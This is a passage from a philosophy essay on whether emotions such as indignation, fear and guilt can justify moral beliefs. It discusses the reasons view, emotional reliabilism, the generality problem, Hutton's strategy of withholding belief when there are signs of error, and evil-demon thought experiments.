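If emotions need reasons, the demand for reasons has to end somewhere. Deonna and Teroni reject the view that Ruth's indignation is justified by a prior, justified judgement that the remark was wrong. On that view, animals and infants never have justified emotions, and a man's anger at being abused for his origins is unjustified unless he has first judged the abuse to be offensive. The view would also be circular here, because the emotion was supposed to justify the moral judgement.

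They are also unconvinced that people intuit an act's value before they respond to it emotionally. They see no good evidence for such intuitions and doubt that intuitions would help justify the emotion. If you think a remark was innocent, and all I can say for my anger is that I somehow intuited that the remark was offensive, you will still think my anger is unjustified.

Deonna and Teroni's own account appeals to the emotion's cognitive base. Suppose a dog is dangerous in the circumstances because it has big teeth and is behaving erratically. On their account, these features constitute the danger, meaning that this particular danger is nothing more than those features. Sam can be aware of the teeth and the behaviour without thinking of them as dangerous. His fear is justified if it is based on his awareness of features that constitute a danger in his situation. It is also justified if he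 only seems to be aware of such features, provided they would constitute a danger if they were real.

On this account, Ruth's indignation is justified if the features she noticed, such as the manager's mockery of an honest question in front of the team, are what made the remark wrong. She need not have thought about wrongness beforehand. Her indignation at the half-heard quotation is also justified, because a real insult of that kind would have been wrong. When an emotion is based on a belief, that belief must be justified too. Deonna and Teroni imagine Sylvia, who fears losing her fortune because she believes that a company is about to be sold. If she has no good reason to believe this, her fear is unjustified.

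The same awareness then justifies the judgement. If Ruth's indignation is a response to the features that made the remark wrong, and it leads her to believe the remark was wrong, her belief is justified too. But if those features justify the belief, it is not obvious why she needs the indignation. Deonna and Teroni agree that people can reach justified evaluative judgements without emotion, but they think emotions often succeed where cooler thinking would fail. Jim rushes out of a conference room saying that the situation was deeply embarrassing. His embarrassment was a response to subtle cues in the audience that he cannot now describe. If he had thought it over calmly, he might have missed those cues or given them too little weight. The emotion helps him base his judgement on good reasons, but it does not seem to be a further reason itself.

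### How much access does the account require?

Deonna and Teroni require the person to be aware of the features in the cognitive base, but not to be able to explain how those features justify her emotion, because she can be justified without being able to show that she is. She also does not have to be aware of the concerns behind the emotion. Mark is proud when a little girl wins a prize because she is his niece and he loves her, but his pride can be justified even if it takes him completely by surprise. The requirement is weaker still for Sylvia, whose belief may rest on a long chain of reasoning. They are inclined to say it is enough if she once formed the beliefs in the chain and has not changed her mind, though they think their account would still hold under a stricter rule.

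The account is therefore only partly internalist. The second Ruth has the same thoughts and feelings as the first but works in an office where such remarks are affectionate teasing. If both women seem to be aware of an attempt to humiliate Daniel, both are justified, since such an attempt would be wrong. But if they are aware only of the words and the laughter, which may constitute a wrong in one office and not in the other, the account appears to imply that only the first Ruth is justified, and no internalist can accept that. Deonna and Teroni also concede that their account would fail if emotions were very unreliable, because an emotion would then respond to the right features only by luck.

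### The gap problem

Echeverri denies that awareness of the right features is enough to justify an emotion. Someone who knows that a glass contains H2O, but not that H2O is water, should not conclude that the glass contains water, even though it does. Likewise, even if a dog's teeth and behaviour constitute a danger, someone who is aware of them only as teeth and behaviour is not justified in being afraid. Some harmless dogs have big teeth or move erratically out of joy.

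Deonna and Teroni can answer the point about harmless dogs by adding to the base whatever distinguishes this dog from those. The comparison with water is harder to answer, because Ruth could know exactly what the manager said, what he meant by it and how Daniel felt, and still sensibly ask whether the remark was wrong.

She could close the gap by adding the premise that features like these make a remark wrong. But then she needs justification for that premise. Echeverri argues that this justification cannot come from the emotion, because the premise is supposed to license the emotion. If it comes from another source, people can recognise value without the emotion, and if there is no justification, we are left with scepticism about value.

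A related argument is that the reasons for emotions are themselves evaluative. People explain their anger by saying things like "he humiliated her" or "that was obviously offensive". If these are the real grounds of the anger, the person must have grasped the value before she became angry, so the anger can't be what revealed it. Cowan objects that this begs the question against those who think we sometimes first recognise value through emotion. He has a point, since Ruth might call the remark humiliating only because her indignation has already led her to see it that way. Still, some moral emotions clearly rest on prior evaluations. Echeverri gives the example of the indignation that many people felt at Donald Trump's election because they judged him unworthy of the office.

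Echeverri proposes to close the gap with dispositions instead of premises. You are calmly watching a gorilla in a zoo when you notice that its cage door is open, and you become afraid. Your friend Peter, who has fed this gorilla since its mother abandoned it, also notices the open door. He stays calm, though he rushes to shut it because someone might be hurt. On this account, your awareness of the open door and your disposition to respond to such things with fear together justify your fear. You move from awareness to fear without any sense of a gap, as an expert birdwatcher moves from seeing a bird's markings to recognising a canary. Echeverri adds that we already allow some such steps without a premise. When you see a red square, your visual system has combined redness with squareness, and you did not need a justified belief that they belonged together.

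This is a plausible account of simple fear, but it helps less with moral beliefs. Echeverri offers it for basic emotions such as fear and disgust, and he thinks that guilt and shame depend on moral and cultural presuppositions. Indignation like Ruth's seems closer to guilt than to the fear of a gorilla. A smooth transition can also be a bad one, since the biased interviewer moves just as smoothly from seeing a woman to suspecting her. Echeverri presents his conditions as necessary rather than sufficient and says that a full theory would have to separate good dispositions from bad ones. But people may well be unable to discover by reflection what makes their own dispositions good.

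### Can an emotion create moral justification?

Cowan grants that emotions need good reasons but denies that they merely pass on the justification those reasons provide. At a work party, James tells his colleagues intimate details about his partner and is then overcome with guilt, based on his belief that he broke her trust. If that belief is unjustified, the guilt justifies nothing. But if it is justified, Cowan thinks the guilt can justify James in believing he acted wrongly, without any other justified moral belief to support it. This new justification emerges from the belief underlying the guilt, somewhat as mental states, on some views, emerge from brain states.

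Cowan accepts that James's justification is not immediate, so emotions like his could end only the regress of *moral* justification. On this proposal, James's guilt cannot justify his moral belief without the fact that he broke his partner's trust, which also explains why he would defend the belief by citing that fact rather than his guilt. If someone then asks why breaking her trust justifies his guilt, he may have to say that it just does, or argue in a circle. Cowan does not think this matters, since we are justified in believing the law of identity even though most of us could not defend it without arguing in a circle either.

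Cowan says that James's guilt arises against a background of commitments, including the thought that trust is important in a relationship, but that none of these directly supports the belief that the disclosure was wrong. This is hard to accept, because "Trust is important" and "I broke her trust" look like the start of a good argument for that belief.

A man might think, for no good reason, that his wife should not talk to other men, and become indignant when he sees her chatting with a neighbour. The cognitive base of his indignation is accurate and justified, but the indignation does not seem to justify believing that she did something wrong. Cowan can say that the man's step from what he saw to his indignation was bad, but the obvious explanation is that the step depended on an unjustified moral commitment. If unjustified commitments can undermine an emotion's support for a belief, justified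 ones probably contribute to that support, and James's guilt may only be passing on moral justification that he already had.

Cowan wonders whether his proposal gives emotions a special role, since an unemotional judgement might arise just as well from the same base and the same commitments. He thinks it may not, unless how the emotion feels does some of the justifying. Suppose that Ruth's colleague Priya heard the same exchange, saw Daniel go quiet, and concluded without feeling anything that the remark was wrong. Her belief seems no less justified than Ruth's, and the same might be true of an AI system's belief, if the system could have such reasons at all.

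An internalist can accept this and say that Ruth's justification lies within her own perspective, in what she noticed about the remark rather than in how her indignation felt. This view also handles the case of the biased interviewer better than emotional dogmatism does, at least when her bias does not make it seem to her that she has noticed real signs of duplicity.

Jim's case is awkward for this kind of internalist. After he leaves the conference room, he can remember his embarrassment but not the cues that caused it, so the feeling is the only ground he can still access. Those of us who would take his word for it probably do so because we assume he was responding to something that really happened in the room.

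## What does reliabilism require of emotions, and do human emotions meet it?

Whether we should take Jim's word about the conference room depends partly on how often he gets embarrassed for no reason. If he rarely does, his embarrassment is a good sign that something embarrassing happened, even though he can no longer say what. It is not a good sign if he does so several times a day. Reliabilists think that a tendency to get things right is what justifies a belief, whether or not the believer knows about that tendency.

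The best-known version of reliabilism comes from Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". Goldman asked what typical sources of unjustified belief, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, have in common. According to *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), his answer was that they often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning do not. In its simplest form, process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

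Goldman's list of faulty processes also includes "reliance on emotional attachment". But an attachment to someone differs from an emotional response to what happens to him. Ruth would be relying on an attachment if she sided with Daniel because she is fond of him. Her indignation at the manager's remark belongs on the list only if that kind of indignation often leads to false beliefs.

The reliability of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. If someone's memory gives her 1,000 beliefs and 950 of them are true, it is 95% reliable. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, because he thinks our ordinary concept of justification is vague, much as "expensive" is. Most reliabilists put the threshold below 100%, so on their view a justified belief can be false.

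Reliabilists usually count the beliefs that a process would produce across a range of situations, but they disagree about which situations matter. The second Ruth's new colleagues tease one another affectionately. Her indignation at put-downs is unreliable if the relevant situations are those close to her own, but it may be as reliable as the first Ruth's if they are the situations in which indignation normally operates. Either way, she cannot find out how reliable it is just by reflecting.

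Some processes, such as inference, start from other beliefs. Good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so Goldman judges these processes by whether they yield mostly true beliefs when they start from true ones. He also requires the starting beliefs to be justified. So a reliabilist can agree with Cowan that James's guilt justifies nothing if it starts from an unjustified belief, even if guilt is generally very reliable.

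### Applying the theory to emotions

In Harrison's formulation of emotional reliabilism, a person's emotional experience can immediately and defeasibly justify her value belief if and only if forming value beliefs based on emotional experience is a reliable process. How the emotion feels and her reasons for it don't matter in themselves. Critics deny that reliability is necessary for justification, and they use imaginary cases of reliable clairvoyance to argue that it isn't sufficient either. Still, the view has clear advantages over emotional dogmatism.

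Reliabilism gives a simple explanation of the biased interviewer case. Suspicion that responds to a candidate's evasive answers presumably leads to true beliefs more often than suspicion that comes from a bias against women. The woman who forgets that she immersed herself in racist propaganda is no longer a problem either, because forgetting where her suspicions came from does not make them more accurate. And the small child who feels indignant for the first time can have a justified belief if her tendency to feel indignation is reliable, even if she has no view about whether it is.

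Harrison borrows a later formulation of Goldman's to explain how someone can have justification that she does not use. Roughly, a person has justification for believing something if applying her reliable processes to her present state of mind would lead her to believe it. This applies to the version of Ruth who feels indignant but whose belief that the remark was wrong comes only from her dislike of the manager.

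The reliability of a person's emotion-based beliefs can differ from the share of her emotions that are fitting. If Ruth believed that an act was wrong every time she felt indignant at it, the two figures would be equal, because her indignation fits exactly when the matching belief is true. They can differ if she sometimes feels indignant but withholds belief, or if she misidentifies what she feels. For example, she might mistake her envy of a rival's prize for indignation and conclude that the rival cheated. If the prize is enviable and the rival won it fairly, her envy is fitting but her belief is false.

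Harrison says that emotional reliabilism requires a person's emotions to represent value accurately most of the time. This requirement applies to people who believe whatever they feel, but Hutton's defence of emotion-based beliefs depends on some people being exempt from it.

### How emotions could track value

A visual experience of a book seems trustworthy partly because the book causes it. But many philosophers doubt that evaluative properties cause anything. If wrongness has no effects, it cannot cause Ruth's indignation, and any match between the two may seem to be luck.

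The first of Harrison's two replies is that reliability may not require causal contact with what a belief is about. People reliably form true beliefs about which numbers are prime, although numbers presumably do not cause anything. This shows that causal contact is not always necessary, but it does little to show that indignation is reliable, because people work out whether a number is prime by calculating, and Ruth did nothing similar before she became indignant.

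The second reply is better. A dog's sharp teeth and snarling cause people to fear it, and those same features make it fearsome. Philosophers say that evaluative properties supervene on ordinary ones, meaning that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. Hutton calls the ordinary features on which a value depends its base properties.

The manager's remark is wrong because of his words, his aim and their effect on Daniel. Ruth becomes indignant because she hears the words, infers the aim and sees the effect. If most of the combinations of features that trigger her indignation make an act wrong, her indignation will usually fit, even though wrongness itself causes nothing. Deonna and Teroni also hold that emotions respond to the features that constitute a value. But they ask whether Ruth was aware of the features that made this remark wrong, whereas a reliabilist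 asks how often the features that trigger her indignation make an act wrong.

A person can be reliable in this sense and still overlook most of the wrongs around her. Someone who feels indignant only at murder and torture, for example, will have almost no false beliefs based on indignation. Her insensitivity to other wrongs may be a serious moral fault, but it does not lower her reliability, because the ratio includes only the beliefs she forms.

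Reliabilism about moral belief need not involve emotion. According to a review of his book *Moral Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Russ Shafer-Landau holds that moral facts do not depend on what anybody thinks, and that only ordinary descriptive facts have causal effects. He thinks that some general principles are self-evident, such as that it is wrong to taunt and threaten the vulnerable. Verdicts on particular cases are never self-evident, and the principles do not logically entail them. But he thinks we can know these verdicts without inferring them if we reach them by generally reliable methods of moral thought, even if we do not know that the methods are reliable.

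This stops the regress of justification much as emotional reliabilism does. Shafer-Landau compares moral judgement with the practical expertise of mechanics and teachers of Latin, who can often tell that something is wrong before they can say what. But Priya, who judged the remark wrong without feeling anything, could be using a reliable method too. His theory therefore supports the claim that reliability can justify moral beliefs, but not that emotions have a special part in it.

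The reviewer is puzzled by the idea that there could be correct moral norms that nobody can discover, and compares them to correct table manners that nobody can detect. This is mainly an objection to Shafer-Landau's realism. A reliabilist could instead hold that moral facts depend on human needs and interests. Hutton argues that even quasi-realists, who start from the idea that moral judgements express attitudes, can distinguish reliable habits of moral judgement from unreliable ones.

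### The generality problem

Only a repeatable type of process can have a ratio of true beliefs to all beliefs, and any particular process belongs to many types. When Ruth forms the belief that the remark was wrong, her process is an instance of relying on emotion, on indignation, on indignation at put-downs, and on indignation on a weekday morning. These types may differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman insist in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that a fully worked-out reliabilism has to specify clearly enough which processes it relies on. Otherwise it does not determine which beliefs are justified.

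In Harrison's example, a specialist in dog behaviour has a fear of dogs that is an excellent guide to which dogs are fearsome, but her other fears are very poor guides. Whether her fear counts as reliable can therefore depend on whether we assess her fear of dogs alone or all her fears together. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has 100 fears and believes all of them. Nineteen of her 20 fears of dogs fit, but only 36 of the other 80, which are fears of spiders, heights, strangers and so on.

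| Description of the process | Fears | Fitting fears | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of dogs | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Fear of anything else | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Fear | 100 | 55 | 55% |

When a snarling dog frightens the specialist, the process that forms her belief that the dog is fearsome can be described as fear of a dog or simply as fear. Fear of a dog is 95% reliable, so if that description is the relevant one, her belief is very likely justified. If the relevant description is simply fear, the process is only 55% reliable and her belief probably isn't justified, even though nothing about her or the dog is different.

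Harrison thinks the narrower description is right. It would be odd to distrust the specialist's fear of dogs because of how she feels about spiders, just as it would be odd to distrust a person's excellent eyesight because she is hard of hearing. But a description can also be too narrow. The process "being afraid of this dog at this moment" yields a single belief, so it is either 100% or 0% reliable. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* points out that if processes were described this narrowly, every true belief would be justified and every false belief unjustified.

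Reliabilists have proposed principles for choosing a description between these extremes. Some appeal to the evidence on which a person bases her belief, others to the problem the process solves or the procedure it follows. Harrison says an emotional reliabilist can adopt whichever principle she finds most plausible, though Harrison prefers to describe the process by what the person has learned to recognise through emotion.

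The interviewer case is less straightforward than it first seemed, because both versions of the interviewer form a belief through suspicion of a job candidate. Harrison distinguishes suspicion that responds to the features that make a candidate duplicitous from suspicion that comes from bias. The distinction is natural, but describing a process as responding to features that really do make people duplicitous almost guarantees that it is reliable. A fairer description would be something like "suspicion of people who avoid eye contact". That description leaves open how often the suspicion is right, and it may not be very often, since nervous people also avoid eye contact.

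### Why emotions often fail to fit

Hutton explains why the reliability of emotions is in doubt by contrasting us with the Confucian sage, who has trained his heart so well that his moral emotions always fit the situation. If the sage believed that an act was wrong whenever he felt indignant at it, all of those beliefs would be true. Hutton argues that most or all of us are unlike the sage, for two reasons.

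Upbringing is one reason emotions can be unreliable. Someone who grows up in a homophobic society will probably tend to feel indignant when he sees two men kissing in public, although they are doing nothing wrong. The features that trigger his indignation are not the ones that make acts wrong. Since every society has moral flaws, Hutton thinks it reasonable to suppose that everyone's emotions misrepresent the value of some things.

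The other is noise, meaning influences that have nothing to do with the act, such as a bad day that makes someone bristle at an innocuous remark. Hutton cites studies suggesting that hangovers, irritating sounds and foul smells also affect moral emotions or judgements, probably by changing people's moods. A bad mood may occasionally make someone indignant at a real wrong she would otherwise have ignored, but random influences generally make any kind of judgement less accurate.

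So if we believed everything our moral emotions suggested, we would believe many falsehoods. Hutton calls this the unreliability problem. He presents it as a problem about moral knowledge, which he thinks requires a reliable way of forming beliefs, but for reliabilists it is also a problem about justification.

The experimental evidence is weak. Hutton says all of it should count as provisional because of the replication crisis in social psychology, and he mentions doubts about research on implicit bias and disgust. He thinks the effect of disgusting smells has held up, citing a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin that found unpleasant smells and tastes had a small to medium effect on moral judgement. But the same meta-analysis found that the overall effect of disgust disappeared after correcting for publication bias. Many of these experiments also measure how harshly people judge an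 act, and someone who judges a wrong act too harshly is still right that it was wrong.

Hutton's argument does not depend much on these studies, because anyone who has snapped at a friend after a bad night knows that moods affect indignation, and the history of prejudice shows that upbringing can too. We cannot learn from the studies whether 5% or 50% of emotions are unfitting. To measure that share, researchers would need an independent way of telling which acts are wrong.

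### Are emotions reliable enough already?

According to Hutton, Sabine Roeser denies that emotions are unreliable enough to cause a problem. Harrison defends a similar position, finding no good theoretical reason to think that emotions are systematically unreliable. For example, beliefs and desires can distort our emotions, as when a man hurrying home for the last episode of a series gets angry at people for walking slowly. But beliefs and desires can also improve emotions. Someone who knows how difficult a piece of music is to play will be better at admiring the performances that deserve it.

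Emotions might also be unreliable because value is hard to detect. People disagree much more about whether a joke is offensive than about whether a door is blue. Harrison replies that if value were too obscure for our emotions to detect, it would presumably be too obscure for reasoning as well, and we would have to give up most of what we think we know about value.

This answer shows that distrusting emotions on these grounds would have unwelcome consequences, but not that emotions are reliable. Harrison also asks her opponents for a reason to think that emotions are too unreliable ever to justify anything. Hutton needs only the weaker claim that most people's moral emotions are unfitting often enough to fall below whatever threshold of reliability justification requires, and Harrison's arguments do not rule that out.

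Tappolet answers the unreliability problem differently. Harrison quotes her as saying that "more often than not, emotions misfire", and Hutton reports that she denies that knowledge requires a reliable way of forming beliefs. If she is right, the unreliability of emotions is no longer an objection, but reliabilism also no longer explains how emotions justify beliefs, so a reliabilist cannot use this reply.

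Terence Cuneo and Adam Pelser appeal to people whose emotions are exceptionally good. Pelser argues that virtues are partly dispositions to have the right emotions towards the right objects, so anyone who has some virtues has some reliable emotions. Carter objects that virtuous people are a minority. People do not have to be virtuous to get justified beliefs from their eyesight, and if emotions justify beliefs much as perception does, ordinary people should be able to rely on them too. The objection is especially serious for anyone who hopes emotions will stop the regress, because most people would then have moral beliefs without foundations.

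Carter's objection does not affect the claim that emotions *can* justify beliefs, since some people's emotions might. Pelser's reply is also less elitist if people can be virtuous in some areas of life but not others. Someone might be fair-minded about how managers treat their staff but very jealous at home, and her indignation at work could be reliable even if her indignation at her husband is not. But the reply then depends on the narrow descriptions that raised the generality problem.

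Sceptics about virtue doubt that many people have even these partial virtues. In a 1972 study by Isen and Levin, people who had just found a dime in a payphone were much more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Some philosophers infer that circumstances explain conduct better than character does. Harrison mentions the reply that picking up papers is too trivial to reveal much about character. The study also measured helping rather than emotion, so it is at best indirect evidence about how often indignation is fitting.

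A more serious worry is that people may be unable to train their emotions, because they seldom find out when those emotions were wrong. A driver who misjudges distances will soon hit something, but being amused by a cruel joke has no such obvious consequence. Harrison replies that some emotions do get this kind of correction, since people who do not fear dangerous things tend to get hurt. In other cases, the disapproval of people we respect can correct us, as when a man laughs at a joke that his mother finds cruel. This reply is more convincing for fear than for indignation, because the man from the homophobic society probably respects people who share his prejudice, and their approval will strengthen it.

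### Withholding belief when there are signs of error

In his own reply, Hutton accepts that most people's emotions are unreliable but argues that their emotion-based beliefs can still be reliable. He illustrates this with two women, Amina and Saira, whose eyesight is equally good. By day, 99% of their visual experiences are accurate, but at night only 50% are, and each woman has as many experiences by night as by day. Amina believes everything she sees, so 74.5% of her beliefs are true. Saira believes what she sees by day but withholds judgement at night, so 99% of her beliefs are true.

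The same can happen with emotions. Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth has 100 moral emotions, of which 60 fit and 40 do not. If she believed them all, her beliefs would be 60% reliable. Instead she withholds belief whenever she notices a sign that something is wrong, which happens with 30 of the unfitting emotions and 10 of the fitting ones. She forms beliefs from the remaining 60, and 50 of these beliefs are true. Her emotions still fit only 60% of the time, but her beliefs are now about 83% reliable.

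Being cautious is not enough by itself. If Ruth withheld belief at random on half of her emotions, she could expect to end up with about 30 true beliefs and 20 false ones, and her reliability would still be 60%. More generally, let *p* be the share of her emotions that fit, *f* the share of her fitting emotions on which she withholds belief, and *u* the share of her unfitting emotions on which she does so. The reliability of her beliefs is then

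*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)].

This is higher than *p* exactly when *u* is greater than *f*, as long as some of her emotions fit and some do not. In the example, *u* is 75% and *f* is about 17%. The signs need not be very accurate, but they must be more common among unfitting emotions than among fitting ones. Ruth also gives up 10 true beliefs by using them.

Hutton describes several signs, noticeable to ordinary people, that an emotion may be misleading. You may be embarrassed to find yourself indignant at a remark, or unsure whether it was really wrong. You may be in a mood that makes no sense to you. Hutton contrasts a backpacker who feels ill at ease after being robbed and cheated with someone made irritable by a neighbour's lawnmower. The backpacker's mood may make him more alert to real threats, but the lawnmower has no bearing on whether anyone is behaving badly.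 An emotion may also conflict with your other beliefs, as when you are indignant at one person for something you consider harmless in another. The people around you may also react differently.

These signs can work without the further belief that Kriegel demands. Ruth only has to be someone who would hesitate if there were a sign of error. She does not have to believe that her indignation is reliable or that no such sign is present.

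In one of Hutton's numerical models, a person's emotions are fitting 80% of the time, and treating embarrassment and similar feelings about her own emotions as warning signs raises the reliability of her beliefs to 95%. He says these feelings are no more reliable than her other emotions, because they too are right 80% of the time. But this comparison understates how much the model assumes. Only 20% of her emotions are unfitting, so random embarrassment would be right only 20% of the time. For her embarrassment to be right 80% of the time, she must be good at telling her unfitting emotions from the others. In the model, she is embarrassed by 80% of her unfitting emotions and only 5% of her fitting ones. Hutton offers no evidence that real people come close to this.

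The strategy works better against moods than against upbringing. After three hours' sleep, Ruth may well notice that she is snapping at everyone. The biased interviewer has no such clue, because her suspicion feels sensible to her. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may even be embarrassed when he fails to be indignant. Suppose that 20 of Ruth's 40 unfitting emotions came from her upbringing and gave her no sign of error. Even if she caught the other 20, and still withheld belief on 10 fitting ones, 50 of her 70 beliefs (about 71%) would be true.

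Other people can help detect unfitting emotions, but less than Hutton's figures suggest. If two people each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a problem with an unfitting emotion, the chance that at least one notices is 99.75%. But two interviewers from the same background may well share a bias, in which case their chances are not independent. A colleague with a different background would be more useful.

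Hutton admits that his strategy will fail for some people. They may lack skill at noticing the signs, their unfitting emotions may not come with enough signs, or their emotions may be too distorted for filtering to help. He also leaves aside arguments that everybody's moral emotions are radically mistaken. If act-utilitarianism is true, for instance, an act is wrong only when some alternative would have had better consequences, and our indignation may be a very poor guide to that.

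A similar worry is that evolution may have shaped our moral faculties without making them responsive to moral facts, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were reliable. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, replies that evolution did not influence many of our best-supported moral beliefs, and that we can use those to assess the others. If he is right, this helps reliabilism about moral belief in general. It may not help emotional reliabilism much, because the beliefs that evolution did not influence may well come from reasoning rather than emotion.

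The generality problem also affects Hutton's solution. By day, Amina sees as well as Saira does. If the relevant process is "seeing by day", Amina's daytime beliefs are 99% reliable too, even though she also believes her eyes at night. Similarly, a colleague might have the same 100 emotions as Ruth and the same misgivings about 40 of them, but ignore the misgivings and believe every emotion. Her habit is 60% reliable overall. But if "believing an emotion that comes without misgivings" counts as a separate process, it is 83% reliable in her, as it is in Ruth. On that description, she can be as justified as Ruth whenever she has no misgivings, although she would have ignored any she had.

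## Is reliability necessary for justification, and is it enough?

Many internalists think that an unreliable process can produce a justified belief, and their main evidence is a thought experiment about a demon. If they are right, Ruth's indignation might support her belief about the manager's remark no matter how often such indignation misleads her. These internalists also think that a reliable process can produce unjustified beliefs, in which case even a perfect record of fitting emotions would not be enough for justification.

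### The new evil demon

Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, ask us to imagine that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. Simple reliabilism implies that our beliefs would then be unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen reject this implication because they think we would be just as justified in believing what we do, since our experiences and reasoning would be the same as they are now.

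Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* gives a more detailed version. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her mental duplicate, floats in a vat while a supercomputer gives her the same experiences. Almost everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, but she seems to be doing exactly what she should in taking her experiences at face value.

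Lehrer and Cohen explain the intuition by saying that justification measures how well someone has pursued the goal of believing truths and avoiding errors. If we have good reason to trust our eyes, but an improbable misfortune makes them unreliable, we have still pursued that goal well.

They still think reliability matters. They hold that a belief is justified only if the person is probably reliable on the matter, given everything else she accepts. Vicki meets this condition, because what she accepts makes it very unlikely that she is in a vat. Lehrer and Cohen call this personal justification. They contrast it with verific justification, which a belief has only if it would still be supported after we removed all the person's errors. Vicki's beliefs lack verific justification, because one of the errors we would remove is her assumption that nobody is deceiving her.

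Dogmatists also appeal to the demon, but even if the case refutes simple reliabilism, it does not show that an experience can justify a belief by itself. Kriegel discusses a version by Declan Smithies in which the sleeper in Dark Room is a brain in a vat. When the lights seem to come on, the brain still seems justified in believing that there is a laptop in front of it, although its experiences of laptops are completely unreliable. Smithies takes this to show that the experience justifies the belief by its phenomenal character. Kriegel replies that the brain, like the rest of us, has a standing belief that it is reliable, and this may partly explain the justification.

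### Two demons for the emotions

A demon could interfere with Ruth's moral beliefs in two different ways. One is to deceive her about the facts by making her hallucinate the whole meeting. This deceived Ruth seems to hear the manager mock Daniel and see Daniel go quiet, and she feels just what the original Ruth feels. Her belief that the manager's remark was wrong is not true, because nobody made the remark.

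The demon could instead let Ruth see the facts accurately but make her emotions respond wrongly to them. Suppose she hears the manager thank Daniel for his question and knows the thanks are sincere, but the demon makes her indignant anyway. I will call her the scrambled Ruth.

 

The deceived Ruth seems to have good reason for her indignation, because the remark she seems to hear would be wrong. The scrambled Ruth can point only to her feeling, and it is much harder to believe that she is justified in thinking it was wrong to thank Daniel. Emotional dogmatism implies that she too has prima facie justification. The reasons view, at least in Deonna and Teroni's version, better explains the difference between the cases, since only the deceived Ruth has apparent reasons for her emotion.

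The scrambled Ruth is also not a mental duplicate of the original Ruth, because they are aware of different remarks. Vicki's case is troubling for reliabilists because she has a reliable counterpart with exactly the same experiences, and the scrambled Ruth's case includes no such counterpart.

Harrison argues more generally that the demon poses no problem for emotional reliabilism. She imagines a woman in the ordinary world and her mental duplicate in a demon's world. Each experiences an approaching snake with sharp fangs, becomes afraid, and believes that it is fearsome. If the ordinary woman is reliable about what is fearsome, she must reliably track the features that make things fearsome, such as fangs and aggressive hissing. Harrison infers that the duplicate must track those features too. Yet the duplicate's beliefs about what is fearsome are supposed to be mostly false. If being fearsome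 means meriting fear, Harrison thinks the demon could make them false only by changing what merits fear in his world. The two women would then differ in a relevant respect, so it would not be surprising if only one had a justified belief.

This argument fails if the duplicate is hallucinating. Two people can have the same experience of fangs even if only one of them is tracking fangs, because tracking requires that the experience generally occur when fangs are there. A demon who makes the duplicate hallucinate breaks that connection without changing what merits fear. This is Lehrer and Cohen's demon case with an emotion added to the victim's experiences.

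Harrison could reply that the duplicate's fear is not at fault. A reliabilist could judge an emotion as Goldman judges reasoning, by whether it leads to true beliefs when the person starts from true ones. The deceived Ruth's indignation passes this test. But her moral belief also depends on her belief that the manager made the remark, and if that belief is unjustified under reliabilism, the original problem returns. Harrison wants to assess emotional reliabilism independently of reliabilism in general, but here its prospects depend on the general theory's account of perception.

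Her claim about the relevant difference is also doubtful. The second Ruth, whose new colleagues tease one another affectionately, has the same thoughts and feelings as the first. What merits indignation is the same in both offices, but the remarks differ in ways that neither woman can detect. Harrison could say that this difference makes it acceptable that only one of them has a justified belief. But *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* describes the demon intuition as the judgement that our duplicates have all the same justified beliefs as we do, even though theirs are false. People who share this intuition already know that the duplicates' surroundings differ from ours, and they think the difference does not affect justification.

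### What reliabilists say about the demon's victims

Harrison reports Goldman's 1988 distinction between strong and weak justification. A belief is strongly justified if a suitable process produced it, and weakly justified if the person formed it blamelessly. The deceived Ruth's belief would be weakly but not strongly justified, which explains why it seems unfair to criticise her.

But it doesn't take much to be blameless. A man who grew up in a homophobic society may be blameless for believing that two men were wrong to kiss in public, if nobody he met ever gave him reason to doubt it. The deceived Ruth seems more than blameless, because the remark she thinks she heard really would have been wrong.

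Some reliabilists, including Jack Lyons, take what Graham, following Ernest Sosa, calls the "heroic" line. They deny that perceptual beliefs like Vicki's are justified but usually grant that she is rational to hold them. "Rational" also describes the deceived Ruth better than "blameless" does. But this line makes the disagreement partly verbal, because many internalists, as Graham notes, use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably. Reliabilists who take it still have to explain why justification, in their sense, deserves more attention than rationality.

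Others argue that the victims' beliefs are justified because the processes that formed them are reliable in more favourable circumstances. Goldman once proposed assessing reliability in "normal worlds", worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. According to Graham, he abandoned this idea two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen. In the example, aliens accurately detect their surroundings through clairvoyance waves, much as we do through light and sound. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance would not be reliable in any world we consider normal.

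Tyler Burge instead considers the circumstances in which a perceptual system acquired its capacity to represent. This gives the desired verdict about both Vicki and the aliens. Graham agrees with the verdict but asks why reliability in one place should justify a belief in another. By analogy, the fact that his Scottish banknotes would buy a coffee in Glasgow does not make them useful in a New Jersey café. He looks for a better explanation in the functions that mental processes acquire through their history.

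Burge's proposal may not help with emotions anyway. He points out that a rabbit's sense of danger could be mostly inaccurate even in its normal surroundings, for example because false alarms harm the rabbit less than missed predators do. On his view, such a sense would not contribute to epistemic justification, however useful it was. Human fear may well be similar. Whether indignation is too depends on what it evolved or developed to do. If it was never particularly accurate, appealing to its normal circumstances cannot justify the deceived Ruth's belief.

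The demon case makes it hard to claim that a justified belief must come from a process that is reliable in the person's present surroundings. It is more plausible to require only that Ruth's indignation would usually fit if she were right about the facts. The deceived Ruth can meet this weaker requirement, unlike the scrambled Ruth.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

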